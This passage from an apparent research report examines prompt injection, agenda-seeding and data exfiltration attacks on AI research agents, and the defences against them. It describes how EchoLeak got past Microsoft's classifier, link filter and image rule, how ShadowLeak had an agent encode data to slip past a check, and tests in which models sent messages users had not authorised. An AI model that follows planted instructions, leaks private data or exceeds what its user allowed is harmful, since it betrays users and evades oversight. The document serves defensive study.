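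SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, did worse than the Llama model it came from. When the user had asked only for a summary, SecAlign-70B replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, compared with 54.0% for the original. Both models replied almost as often to neutral emails (85.1% and 49.8%), so the false claim of authority added little. The main problem was that they treated a request for a summary as permission to reply. SecAlign-70B also warned users about only 54.6% of known injections, compared with 89.8% for the original, although neither model followed any of them.

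Clear limits helped with that kind of failure. In another test, a colleague's email asked the model to do one thing the user had authorised and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The test did not include an attacker, who might have got round the limit by forging an approval.

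### Hundreds of pages with nobody watching

For a research agent, the number of attempts depends mostly on how many hostile pages it reads. Suppose a company runs 1,000 research tasks a month, each reading 200 pages, and 0.2% of attacks on its model succeed. If planted instructions are as rare as Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, about 1.6 of the 200,000 pages read each month will contain one, and the company can expect one successful attack in about 26 years. If an attacker gets a page into every task, the company can expect two successful attacks a month. At the 3.70% rate for Opus 5 browsing without safeguards, it can expect 37 a month.

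These are rough averages, and successes would probably cluster. When the same model reads the same page in many similar tasks, the attack may fail nearly every time or succeed nearly every time. Anthropic notes that one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

Anthropic also argues that its tests favor attackers, because real attackers rarely know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. That is a fair point about attacks on a live system, but an attacker can buy access to a popular model, test attacks in private and publish only the version that works. The attacker must still guess the developer's instructions and the agent's tools, so the private testing will be imperfect. The emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian carried over from one model to others suggest that imperfect testing can still produce a working attack.

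An agent working unattended can't ask its user about a doubtful request, so it loses one of the checks that could distinguish a forged approval from a real one. The user may also never learn that an attack succeeded, because the final report can look normal, as it did in thousands of the competition's successful attacks. To catch these attacks, a developer has to compare the agent's tool calls with the task it was given.

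A more resistant model is still worth using. If a model falls to 0.2% of attacks instead of 3.1%, an attacker with a fixed set of texts succeeds about one-fifteenth as often. Attacks also succeeded in far fewer browsing scenarios against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, where they succeeded in 81 without safeguards. But the evidence doesn't justify giving an unattended agent permissions whose misuse couldn't be undone. In the compression example, the developers should keep the storage key out of the notes even if the agent runs on the most resistant model available, because leaving it out doesn't hurt the engineer and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

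## Can an attack succeed without any instruction?

Most of the prompt injection resistance figures that companies publish measure whether an agent follows injected instructions. An attacker who only wants a report to favor a product can publish claims about it without including any instructions. If claims alone can change the report's conclusion, separating instructions from data isn't enough to protect a research agent, because its job is to draw conclusions from data.

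WARP, the attack on user-generated pages, showed that a planted sentence can get an invented product mentioned. Luo and colleagues set a harder test, in which the attacker had to make an agent rank a worse product first even though the agent had read honest pages favouring a better one. They chose this test because only 9 of the 34 studies they reviewed dealt with how agents plan their searches, and none of those 9 looked at product promotion.

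### Changing the criteria instead of praising the product

The researchers built a small artificial web so they would know the right answer. They took 20 real product categories, such as portable power stations and robot vacuums, invented five products for each, and scored every product on four ordinary buying criteria. The best product led on three of the four. The attacker wanted the agent to choose the third-best product, the target.

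A language model wrote 18 honest pages for each category, including reviews, forum threads and buying guides. In a sparse version of the collection, the category under attack had only six honest pages, as a niche subject might. The agent searched in three rounds, took notes, wrote new queries after each round, and then wrote a short cited report naming a top pick. The researchers ran it 3,520 times across all the attacks and defences.

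In each attack, the attacker added three pages on three different domains without knowing what the agent would search for:

- *Promotion.* An expert review, a comparison and a forum thread all presented the target as the best product.
- *Promotion with instructions.* The same three pages each had an extra sentence asking AI assistants to list the target first.
- *Agenda seeding.* A buying guide reached the usual conclusions but added a passage about an invented technical measure that most reviewers supposedly overlook. The guide didn't mention the target. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explanation, showed the target far ahead on that measure.

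The table gives the share of runs in which the agent picked each product, with 100 runs behind every figure.

| Attack | Target, full collection | Best product, full collection | Target, sparse collection | Best product, sparse collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Promotion with instructions | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

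The agents read the promotional pages in every run and cited them in nearly all, but still sided with the honest majority. Adding an instruction didn't give the attacker a statistically significant advantage. But the instruction was one plain sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that claims alone work better than the carefully revised emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote.

### From the buying guide to the ranking

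One run on portable power stations, using the model Kimi-K3, shows how agenda seeding works.

1. The agent's first, general queries returned the buying guide and the technical explanation along with honest pages.
2. In the second round, the agent searched for the invented measure by name.
3. Only the attacker had written about the measure, so this search led the agent to the laboratory report.
4. The agent added the measure to its comparison and ranked the target first, although the target led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

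Agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs on the full collection and 88% on the sparse one. At least 96% of reports mentioned it.

When an attacker claims that the product they are promoting is the best overall, honest pages can outweigh the claim because they compare the same products and disagree. But honest pages contain nothing about a measure the attacker invented, so all the evidence on that measure comes from the attacker.

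A simple scoring model shows how little weight the new measure needs. Suppose the best product leads the target by d points on the ordinary criteria, and the target leads by g points on the new measure. If the agent gives the new measure a weight of w and everything else a weight of 1 − w, the target wins when

w × g > (1 − w) × d, which is the same as w > d / (d + g)

With d = 1 and g = 5, any weight above one-sixth, or about 17%, is enough. An agent that treated the new measure as one of five equal criteria would give it 20%, which is above that threshold. The agents in the experiment didn't calculate scores this way, but the formula shows the difference between including a criterion and letting it decide the result.

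The three models differed mainly in how much the invented measure affected their choices. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the measure in every report but picked the target in only 2.5% of runs on the full collection and 7.5% on the sparse one. Qwen3.8-Flash picked the target in 22.5% and 47.5%, and Kimi-K3 in 30% on both. All three resisted plain promotion about equally well, so a model that discounts advertising may still accept a bad criterion. The experiment doesn't explain why DeepSeek gave the measure less weight.

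The follow-up search helps the attacker but isn't essential. In 82% of runs on the sparse collection, the attacker's pages about the measure had already turned up in the first round. When Luo and colleagues removed the buying guide and left only those two pages, Qwen and DeepSeek together still picked the target in 18.8% of sparse runs, compared with 27.5% with the guide. The experiment was too small to confirm that difference.

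These rates are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a real product. The collection was tiny, the search engine matched keywords, and the models ran with their reasoning mode switched off. The choice was also unusually clear, since every agent found the best product when there was no attack. Real products are often closer to each other, which makes d smaller and so reduces the weight an attacker needs.

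### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues tested four defences with Qwen and DeepSeek on both collections, using 160 runs for each figure below.

| Defence | Target picked under attack | Best product picked under attack | Best product picked without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Injection detection | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Query anchoring | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
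| Verification prompt | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

*Injection detection* uses a model to inspect each new page and discard any that contains commands to an AI. It caught every page with an added instruction and never discarded an honest one. It flagged none of the agenda-seeding pages, because they contained no commands. It also increased token use per run by about 69%.

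*Query anchoring* discards follow-up queries that stray too far from the user's question. The software converts the question and each query into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar the lists are. The limit was set so that 90% of queries from runs without an attack would pass. Query anchoring reduced the share of runs that included a search for the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but the target won just as often.

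The limit removed only 39% of the queries about the measure, because a question about battery performance is reasonable for someone choosing a power station. A stricter limit would also have removed more of the useful queries. No limit on follow-up queries can stop pages that arrive in the first round.

The *verification prompt* tells the agent to cross-check sources, be suspicious of measures that only a few sources report, and base conclusions on claims that several independent sources support. It more than halved the attack's success, but the agent then gave no top pick in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% with one.

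Luo and colleagues count these runs as a loss of usefulness, which seems a little harsh. When the agent was under attack and did name a product, it named the best one about 85% of the time with the defence, compared with about 73% without it. An engineer about to install software may prefer no recommendation to a bad one, although an agent that often declines to choose saves less work.

The researchers propose *provenance tagging*, which records where information came from and which source prompted each search.

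1. The software looks for a named concept, such as an acronym or a capitalised phrase, in each follow-up query.
2. If only one site has mentioned that concept so far, the software tags the query as prompted by a single source.
3. Pages that the agent first finds through the query receive the same tag.
4. The agent may read and cite the tagged pages, but it may not let a criterion or claim supported only by them decide its conclusion.

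The reasoning behind this design is sound, because every page found by searching for a term will mention it, so those pages are not independent evidence that the term matters. The labels in FIDES also follow data through a system, but they don't record what led the agent to look for it.

Tagging prevented 8 of the 32 wrong picks without affecting runs that had no attack. It took effect in only 21% of attacked runs, because it requires a follow-up query about a concept that only one site has mentioned. When the attacker replaced the technical explanation with a second buying guide on another domain, tagging reduced the target's wins only from 18.8% to 17.5%. A second domain costs very little, so counting sites is a weak test of whether sources are independent.

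### Deciding what counts before reading

Luo and colleagues conclude that a defence must check who proposed a criterion and why it matters. In the compression example, an attacker's guide could recommend zstd, as most guides would, and add an invented measure of how well compressed logs survive years of storage. *lzbench* has no figures for that measure, so the attacker's test would be the only test of it.

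A claim record would not solve this by itself. If the attacker published a complete-looking test, the agent could fill in all six fields and give the result the status "measured once", which allows the agent to recommend a trial. The agent needs a separate entry for the claim that the measure matters, with evidence linking the measure to something the engineer cares about, such as lost data.

A simpler precaution is for the engineer to list the criteria before the agent reads anything. The agent would rank the libraries on those criteria and report any new criteria separately, so the engineer could decide whether to add them. An engineer who is new to the subject and doesn't know which criteria to list would still see any important ones the agent found. Luo and colleagues did not test this precaution.

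### Why anchoring worked against another attack

Pan and colleagues also tested a defence called anchoring, which worked much better. With five planted documents, it cut the weighted share of contaminated claims in reports from 38.5% to 18.3% on 10 questions. The reports' quality score rose from 0.50 to 0.62, probably because the agent stayed closer to the question.

In the FORGE attack, each planted document contains a step-by-step argument from an accepted fact to a false claim, and later documents cite the earlier ones as if they were independent research. The attack depends heavily on the agent's plan. The researchers took lists of sub-questions from runs with one planted document and from runs with five, then fixed each list and varied the number of planted documents in the search results.

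| Source of the sub-questions | One planted document in the results | Five planted documents in the results |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the less contaminated list, adding four more documents made no difference to the report. The extra documents had little effect when the plan included no questions about the attacker's subject, so protecting the plan was a promising defence.

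Pan's team anchored the agent by putting the user's question back into the prompt whenever the agent wrote sub-questions or drew lessons from what it had read. Luo's team instead let the agent write its queries and then removed those that failed a similarity test. Luo's result shows that this kind of filter is weak, but it doesn't show how well Pan's method would work against agenda seeding.

In one FORGE example, an agent asked about commercial nuclear fusion drifted towards sonofusion, a fringe idea that sound waves can produce fusion. Reminding the agent of the original question can expose this drift. A reminder is less likely to expose an invented measure of battery performance, because the measure fits a question about batteries.

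The studies also measured different outcomes. Pan and colleagues measured how much of a report reflected the attacker's story, while Luo's team recorded which product came first. A report can contain half as many contaminated claims and still recommend the wrong product.

Anchoring also reduced contamination in two other research agents, from 7.5% to 4.0% in Perplexica and from 15.9% to 6.6% in DeerFlow, although results varied widely between questions. Pan and colleagues warn that an attacker could evade anchoring by wording the planted documents more like the user's question.

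### A mixed case with steering and orders

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of planted pages that leads an agent away from its question. The first page matches one of the agent's queries and points it to an invented subject on which only the attacker has published. More pages keep the agent on that subject, and the last one supplies the attacker's answer. This attack includes instructions, since the pages recommend the next search and the last one contains an explicit order.

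The researchers tested the attack on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article. It made four models from 2024 and 2025 give the attacker's answer in 23–64% of cases. Putting all the hostile text on one page, instead of chaining it across several, reduced the success rate with Qwen2.5-32B from 39% to 12%.

Without the last page, which contained the final order, the agents never gave the attacker's answer. But the steering alone still lowered the share of correct answers from 68% to 24% with Qwen2.5-32B and from 71% to 61% with QwQ-32B.

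Defences that target orders could therefore act on this attack. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted, reduced the attack's success rate on HotpotQA with all four models, from 64% to 22% with Llama-3.3-70B and from 23% to 20% with DeepSeek-R1-32B.

### Pages that seem to confirm each other

The usual advice for judging a doubtful claim is to look for another source. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested what happens when an attacker has written the other sources too. Their benchmark, HAE-GEO, contains 72,039 real web pages about eight kinds of product, such as sunscreen and power banks. The researchers added 770 pages promoting 154 invented brands, and wrote three versions of those pages:

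- a direct claim with little support
- the same claim within a plausible guide, review or news item
- the same claim backed by ratings, certificates, test reports and customer comments spread across different kinds of page

Ten models answered 120 questions under each version. The table shows how often the final answer recommended an invented brand for three of the models. It counts only runs in which the agent had come across such a brand. The cautious prompt told the agent to verify important claims and watch for sources that only seemed independent.

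| Model and prompt | Direct claim | Plausible page | Apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, ordinary | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, cautious | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cautious | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi-K3, ordinary | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Kimi-K3, cautious | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |

The figures are not comparable with those for agenda seeding, because Bi and colleagues counted weak recommendations such as "worth considering", while Luo's team counted only first place. Still, the results show that after reading pages with no instructions in them, fairly recent models from leading companies can recommend brands that don't exist.

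Apparent confirmation made the attack more effective on average, though not for every model. Recommendations of invented brands rose from 28.6% for direct claims to 38.6% for apparent confirmation. The cautious prompt raised the share of runs with a successful independent check from about 2% to 17%. That share was the same for all three versions of the pages, so a lack of checking doesn't explain the increase in recommendations.

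With the cautious prompt, agents visibly accepted an invented brand and then found independent evidence about it in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those. These counts suggest that late checks were rare but usually helped, whereas the paper concludes that checking rarely leads an agent to correct itself, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, and it leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, whose intermediate reasoning the researchers couldn't see.

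Bi and colleagues also found that turning on the reasoning mode of Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B reduced recommendations of invented brands by 9 to 20 percentage points. The agenda-seeding results, which come from models with reasoning turned off, may therefore overstate the danger to agents that reason before answering. The cautionary prompt added about two tool calls per question, increased token use by about a quarter, and made the answers slightly less useful for all ten models.

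### True evidence for a different question

An attacker may not need to write anything false. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked which film officially won the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds an accurate page about the film that was announced first and gives that film as its answer, even though the page answers a different question.

To produce such cases, the researchers rewrote benchmark questions into similar-looking ones with different answers. They checked the new answers and added pages containing them to the search results. Then they asked three models the original questions from four benchmarks.

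Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Tongyi DeepResearch had the largest fall, from 69.3% to 52.0% on the search benchmark xbench. It gave the answer to the rewritten question in 27% of its runs with the added pages. The added pages raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one benchmark from 43.0% to 52.3%, partly because the model could use a nearby fact as a clue.

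The difference may be partly due to which pages each model opens. On 100 xbench questions, the added pages appeared in the search results every time for both models, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs, while Gemini did so in only 2.

Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the question's exact conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supported. This reduced the share of answers taken from the rewritten question from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added pages rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model seems to have replaced many of those mistakes with others.

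The agent could make the same mistake with the compression library. Suppose its developers publish an honest test showing that it is 40% faster than zstd on images, but the engineer wants to compress text logs. The developers' site is the right source for the test, the figures are accurate, and a citation check would pass. The agent can avoid the error only by comparing the test conditions with the engineer's request.

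### Is this only ordinary misinformation?

One could argue that none of this is a security problem. Companies promoted products with slanted tests and self-serving criteria long before research agents existed, and people have always had to judge such claims for themselves. On this view, an agent that believes a false review makes a mistake a person might also make.

The reply is right about much of the remedy, since checking who wrote a page, tracing claims to their origin and asking whether sources are independent are ordinary ways to deal with misinformation. It may also be right that people would do no better, but none of the studies described here tested this by comparing its agents with people who had read the same pages.

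But "misinformation" is too narrow a name when every page is true, as in Lazy Grounding. Fact-checking the planted pages there would not have prevented any of the errors. Agenda seeding could also work with true pages if a company promoted a real but unimportant measure on which its product led. The experiment used an invented measure, so that version remains untested.

The reply also leaves out the agent's role between the page and the reader. A person who reads a strange buying guide can see which site it came from and decide whether to continue. A research agent may turn the guide's criterion into a search, find more of the attacker's pages, and give its user a ranking with citations. The user usually doesn't see the guide that supplied the criterion.

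These experiments don't show whether search engines would keep most planted pages out of view, because in all of them the researchers added the pages to the search results or to a collection they controlled. Luo and colleagues found no study that had tested planted pages from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

In March 2026, according to Bi and colleagues, a televised consumer investigation in China invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and customer comments about it online. Several public chatbots then listed it among their top choices. Planted claims can therefore reach chatbots' answers, but one demonstration can't show how often this happens.

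The name a developer gives the problem matters most when it determines what gets tested. In the agenda-seeding experiment, an agent with injection detection picked the target in none of 160 runs when the attacker used instructions, but in 32 of 160 runs when the attacker introduced a new criterion. A test limited to instructions would have given this agent a perfect score.

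## Can an agent search the web without giving away secrets?

Every search query and page request a research agent makes goes to someone else's computer. If the agent has read private files, its requests can reveal what those files contain, even if no attacker is involved. The agent can also pick up other people's secrets, since web pages and code repositories sometimes contain passwords and personal details.

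### Four ways for data to leave

An agent doesn't need an email account to leak data. Its ordinary tools offer several routes:

- *A search query.* The search company receives every word of it.
- *A fetched address.* A web address can carry extra text after the site's name, and websites commonly log the full address.
- *An automatically loaded image.* If the agent's answer contains a link to an image, the user's app may fetch the image as soon as it displays the answer.
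- *A message.* Chat apps such as Slack fetch the links in a message to show a preview, so data in a link can leak before anyone clicks on it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, described this risk for chatbots with private data. The security company PromptArmor later found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed to it by default when people used it through Telegram.

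A link created without malicious intent can also leak data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a user who asks where to buy a car nearby. If ChatGPT has information that the user lives in London, it might link to a car site's London page, and opening the link would reveal the user's location to the site. A rule against every link that reflects the conversation would therefore block many useful ones.

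### Leaks from hijacked agents

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could leak secrets through the web addresses it fetches. Their agent could read web pages and search a fictional company's documents, which included a secret about a project. They hid instructions in white text in a blog post. When a user asked for a summary of the post, the instructions directed the agent to look up the secret and include it in the address of the next page it requested.

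The researchers tried 1,068 attacks on each model, using 89 templates in 12 versions each. The success rate ranged from 72.4% for Grok 4 to zero for several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not consistently safer. The 405-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 leaked the secret in 0.1% of runs, compared with 6.0% for the 70-billion version. But the larger of two Qwen3 models leaked it in 28.3% of runs, compared with 8.2% for the smaller one.

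Disguising the instructions generally made them less effective. Several of the most successful templates used well-known tricks that had been public since at least 2023, so a score of zero doesn't show that a model would resist a newer attack. Rall and colleagues also sent the agent straight to the hostile page, with no defences beyond the model's own resistance.

Researchers have found similar leaks in commercial products. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a worker's email and files. An outsider only had to send the worker an email. When the worker later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The worker's app then fetched the image automatically.

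Microsoft guarded this route with a classifier that screened text for injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. Aim Security got past the classifier with an email that read like ordinary business correspondence, and past the filter with a link format the filter didn't recognise. It got past the browser rule by using an approved Microsoft service that could fetch pages from other sites.

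Aim Security reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft's June advisory rated the flaw critical, according to SecurityWeek, and the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a data leak in a production system. That is doubtful, because the security blogger behind Embrace The Red had reported a leak through automatically loaded images in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023 (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). Microsoft fixed Bing Chat in May 2023.

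### ShadowLeak and the restructuring email

The polite email about a company restructuring, OpenAI's example of why screens fail, came from a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company developed the attack. The agent, which had access to the user's Gmail, found an employee's name and address in another message and sent them to an outside site.

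The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user saw nothing unusual and an employer's network monitoring could not have detected it. EchoLeak, by contrast, depended on the user's app to load an image.

Radware's early attempts to extract private data failed because the agent recognised direct requests for it. Its researchers found it fairly easy to make the task seem legitimate, but much harder to get the agent to send the data. They eventually succeeded with an email that led the agent to encode the data first, supposedly to protect it. Radware thinks the encoded data passed a later check because it looked like a harmless string of characters.

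OpenAI says the attack worked 50% of the time, but Radware reports 100%. Both give the same user request, but neither gives the number of attempts. Radware used several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, so the two companies may have tested different versions.

Radware reported the flaw on June 18, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. Radware had seen no attackers using it. After the fix, ChatGPT would open only the exact URLs it was given. Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026) reports that Radware bypassed this restriction with a slightly modified attack it named ZombieAgent.

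### Queries that add up to a secret

An agent can also reveal private facts while doing exactly what its user asked. In an example from *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026), an agent working for a shop called Lee's Market searches twice for the shop's growth in online traffic in 2020. Its next query is about something else but includes the figure 15%. Someone who sees all three queries can guess that the agent found the figure in the shop's files and that traffic grew by 15%.

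The researchers wrote 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which the answer to one helps to find the next. Most chains alternate between a fictional company's documents and public web pages. A second AI model played an observer who sees only the agent's web queries, as a search provider would. The observer had to either answer a specific question about the company or state facts about it without any prompting. The researchers counted a leak if it worked out at least one private fact, fully or partly.

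The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. A task counts as completed only if the agent answered every question in the chain.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to complete tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to complete tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Same privacy training, with all names removed from queries | 52.6% | 1.1% |

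Training for performance alone increased leaks, partly because the agent ran 7.4 web queries per task instead of 3.8. Telling the original model to avoid revealing private information reduced its leak rate only to 25.5%. The same instruction helped Gemma 4 31B much more and StepFun 3.5 Flash hardly at all. It reduced leaks mainly by making agents search the web less, without changing the wording of their queries much.

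The privacy training uses a small classifier that estimates the probability, P, that a set of queries reveals something private. Let w be the agent's latest batch of queries, and let W be that batch together with other recent ones. The agent loses reward equal to the larger of two penalties:

direct penalty = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic penalty = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

Suppose P is 0.3 for the new batch alone, 0.4 for the earlier batches and 0.8 for all of them together. The direct penalty is zero, but the mosaic penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The agent therefore loses reward for a query that looks harmless alone but helps reveal a secret when combined with earlier ones.

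After this training, the agent still ran more web queries than the original (5.1 per task) but included fewer identifying details. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

The same AI model labelled the classifier's training data and judged the results, which may make the method look better than it is. The improvement was still large when Claude Opus 4.7 acted as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, with leaks in 52.0% for the original agent and 14.3% for the privacy-trained one. The researchers trained only small models and designed the tasks to elicit leaks. The private facts were mostly business figures, so the results don't show how often an agent would put an access key in a query.

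### What a network operator can infer

Encryption hides queries from an internet provider but often leaves the names of visited sites visible. A research agent visits so many sites that the list alone can reveal its task. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on a user's own computer. The agents visited about 70–140 domains per question.

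The attacker in this study runs similar agents on questions of their own and records the sites the agents visit. The attacker then shows a language model a few of these records and the list of sites from a stranger's session, and the model guesses the stranger's question.

Jeong and colleagues say they recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of users' questions. This figure reflects average similarity scores, not the share of questions recovered. GPT-4 compared each guess with the original question on a scale from 0 to 1, and the guesses averaged 0.77 for matching the user's purpose and 0.735 for matching the type of source needed. When a language model rated overall similarity, the average was 0.415. An observer would therefore often learn what sort of thing a user wanted to know, but not the exact question.

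The researchers also simulated a week of browsing by invented users and tried to infer 32 traits, such as employment and health insurance. They inferred up to 19 per user with high accuracy, but they had built some of the traits into the users' questions, which made this easier.

Decoys helped only partly. Running one decoy task, on a related subject but with a different aim, alongside the real one reduced the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.61, and running five reduced it to 0.565. The agent also gave less away when it visited fewer sites. Limiting it to a tenth of the usual number reduced the score to 0.61 and barely changed how useful a language model judged the reports to be.

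Jeong and colleagues consider network-level protection, such as a virtual private network (VPN), the only reliable safeguard. A VPN hides which sites the agent visits from the internet provider, but the VPN company may be able to see them instead. It also doesn't hide queries from the search company.

### Telling the model to keep a secret

The easiest control to add is an instruction, but whether it works can depend on the exact wording. *The Framing Gap* tested models that had a confidential value, such as an access token, in their context. A rule against revealing the value "in any form" cut the leak rate from 31.9% to zero. With a rule that listed specific forbidden behaviours but omitted that phrase, models leaked the value in 48.8% of cases.

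In *The Framing Gap* (2026), the ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, although the model leaked in up to 100% of cases when the researchers used it through the developer interface. The product may have extra safeguards, but the researchers couldn't identify them from this experiment. With 48 trials, the product's true leak rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

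### Allowing only known addresses

A developer can instead control where the agent's requests go. A list of trusted sites is an obvious start, but a trusted site may redirect a request elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). OpenAI's system, Safe Url, checks the exact address instead:

1. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records addresses that are already public.
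2. When the agent wants to load a page or image, software looks for the exact address in that record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it automatically.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

An address that contains the engineer's storage key shouldn't be in the record unless someone has already published that address. Encoding the key wouldn't help an attacker, because the software can detect that the address is new without recognising the key.

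The record can't show whether a search query is safe, because many useful queries are new. OpenAI says Safe Url also covers searches in deep research. But a query like the one about 15% looks harmless unless the software also considers earlier queries.

An agent can also leak information through known addresses, because its choice of which one to visit reveals something. A choice between two addresses can convey one bit, and a choice among 1,024 can convey ten. Embrace The Red says this kind of leak remains possible. It suggests stopping the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would slow the leak but not end it.

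A looser rule lets the agent open any address it has received in full, as ChatGPT did after the ShadowLeak fix. This stops the agent from adding a secret to an address. But a hostile page can supply a set of complete addresses, and the agent can still leak data through its choice of which ones to open. OpenAI's independent record is stricter because an address doesn't become acceptable just by appearing on a page the agent has read.

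Neither rule helps if developers forget to apply it. Before the ShadowLeak fix, Radware found that OpenAI restricted the addresses of images shown to users but not those of the pages that the deep research agent opened. Embrace The Red had earlier found that the image check was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps.

### Public research first, private analysis second

Developers can avoid many of these problems by never giving one agent run both private files and the open web. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, explains that its research models search the public web by default and that developers can add private data through prompts, uploaded files or connected services. Adding private data to a run that can search the web creates Willison's lethal trifecta. A safer arrangement has two stages:

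1. An agent with no access to private data researches the public web and saves the relevant passages.
2. Software cuts off the web, and a second run compares those passages with the private documents and writes the report.

The first run can't leak files it has never read, though its queries reveal whatever the user put in the request. The second run may read hostile text among the saved passages, but it has no direct way to send data out. Its report could still leak data if the user's app loads images linked in it, as in EchoLeak, so the app should block outside images and link previews.

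Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* describes how data can leak from one connected tool to another during deep research. The second run should therefore connect only to services that are already allowed to see the private documents.

The main drawback is that private facts can't guide the public search. Most of the tasks in MosaicLeaks would be hard to complete this way, because the agent needs an answer from the company's files to find the next web page. A person can write a follow-up question for another public stage, but that takes time and the new question may reveal private facts.

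A person can also approve individual requests, if these are rare enough that people keep reading them. Even a careful person may miss an encoded key among the random-looking codes in an ordinary link, so the approval prompt should show what private information would be sent and to whom. OpenAI says ChatGPT does this when Safe Url detects such information.

### Secrets that belong to other people

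A programmer may accidentally publish a password in a code repository or in a settings file pasted into a forum post. A research agent that reads the page could spread the password by copying it into its notes, logs or report. Software can reduce this risk by scanning each page for passwords before the model reads it.

The most precise method looks for known formats. For example, many Amazon cloud access key identifiers begin with "AKIA", and some GitHub access tokens begin with "ghp_". Email addresses and payment card numbers also have recognisable patterns. This method raises few false alarms, but it misses keys that have no distinctive format.

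To find those, a scanner can measure how evenly a string uses its characters. This is its entropy, in bits per character:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of the string taken up by each different character. The word "password" has eight letters, with two of the letter s and one each of six others. Its entropy is therefore 6 × (1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) = 2.75 bits. Randomly generated keys usually score higher than words because they repeat fewer characters.

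| String | Length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "password" | 8 | 2.75 |
| "compressionlevel" | 16 | 3.33 |
| A key with 16 different characters | 16 | 4.00 |
| "abcdefghijklmnop" | 16 | 4.00 |
| A checksum that uses 16 characters equally often | 64 | 4.00 |

A scanner with a cutoff of 3.5 would flag the last three strings, although only the key is secret. It would also miss "password", which people use as a password. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so it can't distinguish the key from the first 16 letters of the alphabet. Scanners can do better by also checking length and nearby words such as "token" or "secret".

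Checksums are particularly likely to cause false alarms in software research, because software projects often publish these codes so users can confirm that a downloaded file is intact. Suppose an agent's 200 pages contain 1,000 checksums and similar strings, and two real keys. If the scanner flags them all, only 2 of its 1,002 alarms, or about 0.2%, are real.

These false alarms do less harm if the software replaces only each flagged string with a typed placeholder, such as [POSSIBLE_KEY_1]. The model can then see what kind of data was there, and if repeated strings get the same number, it can also see when two passages contain the same string. If a string matches a known key format and belongs to a stranger, the software should discard the original, since the agent has no legitimate use for it. If only the entropy test flagged the string, the software can store the original outside the model's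 context in case it turns out to be a checksum.

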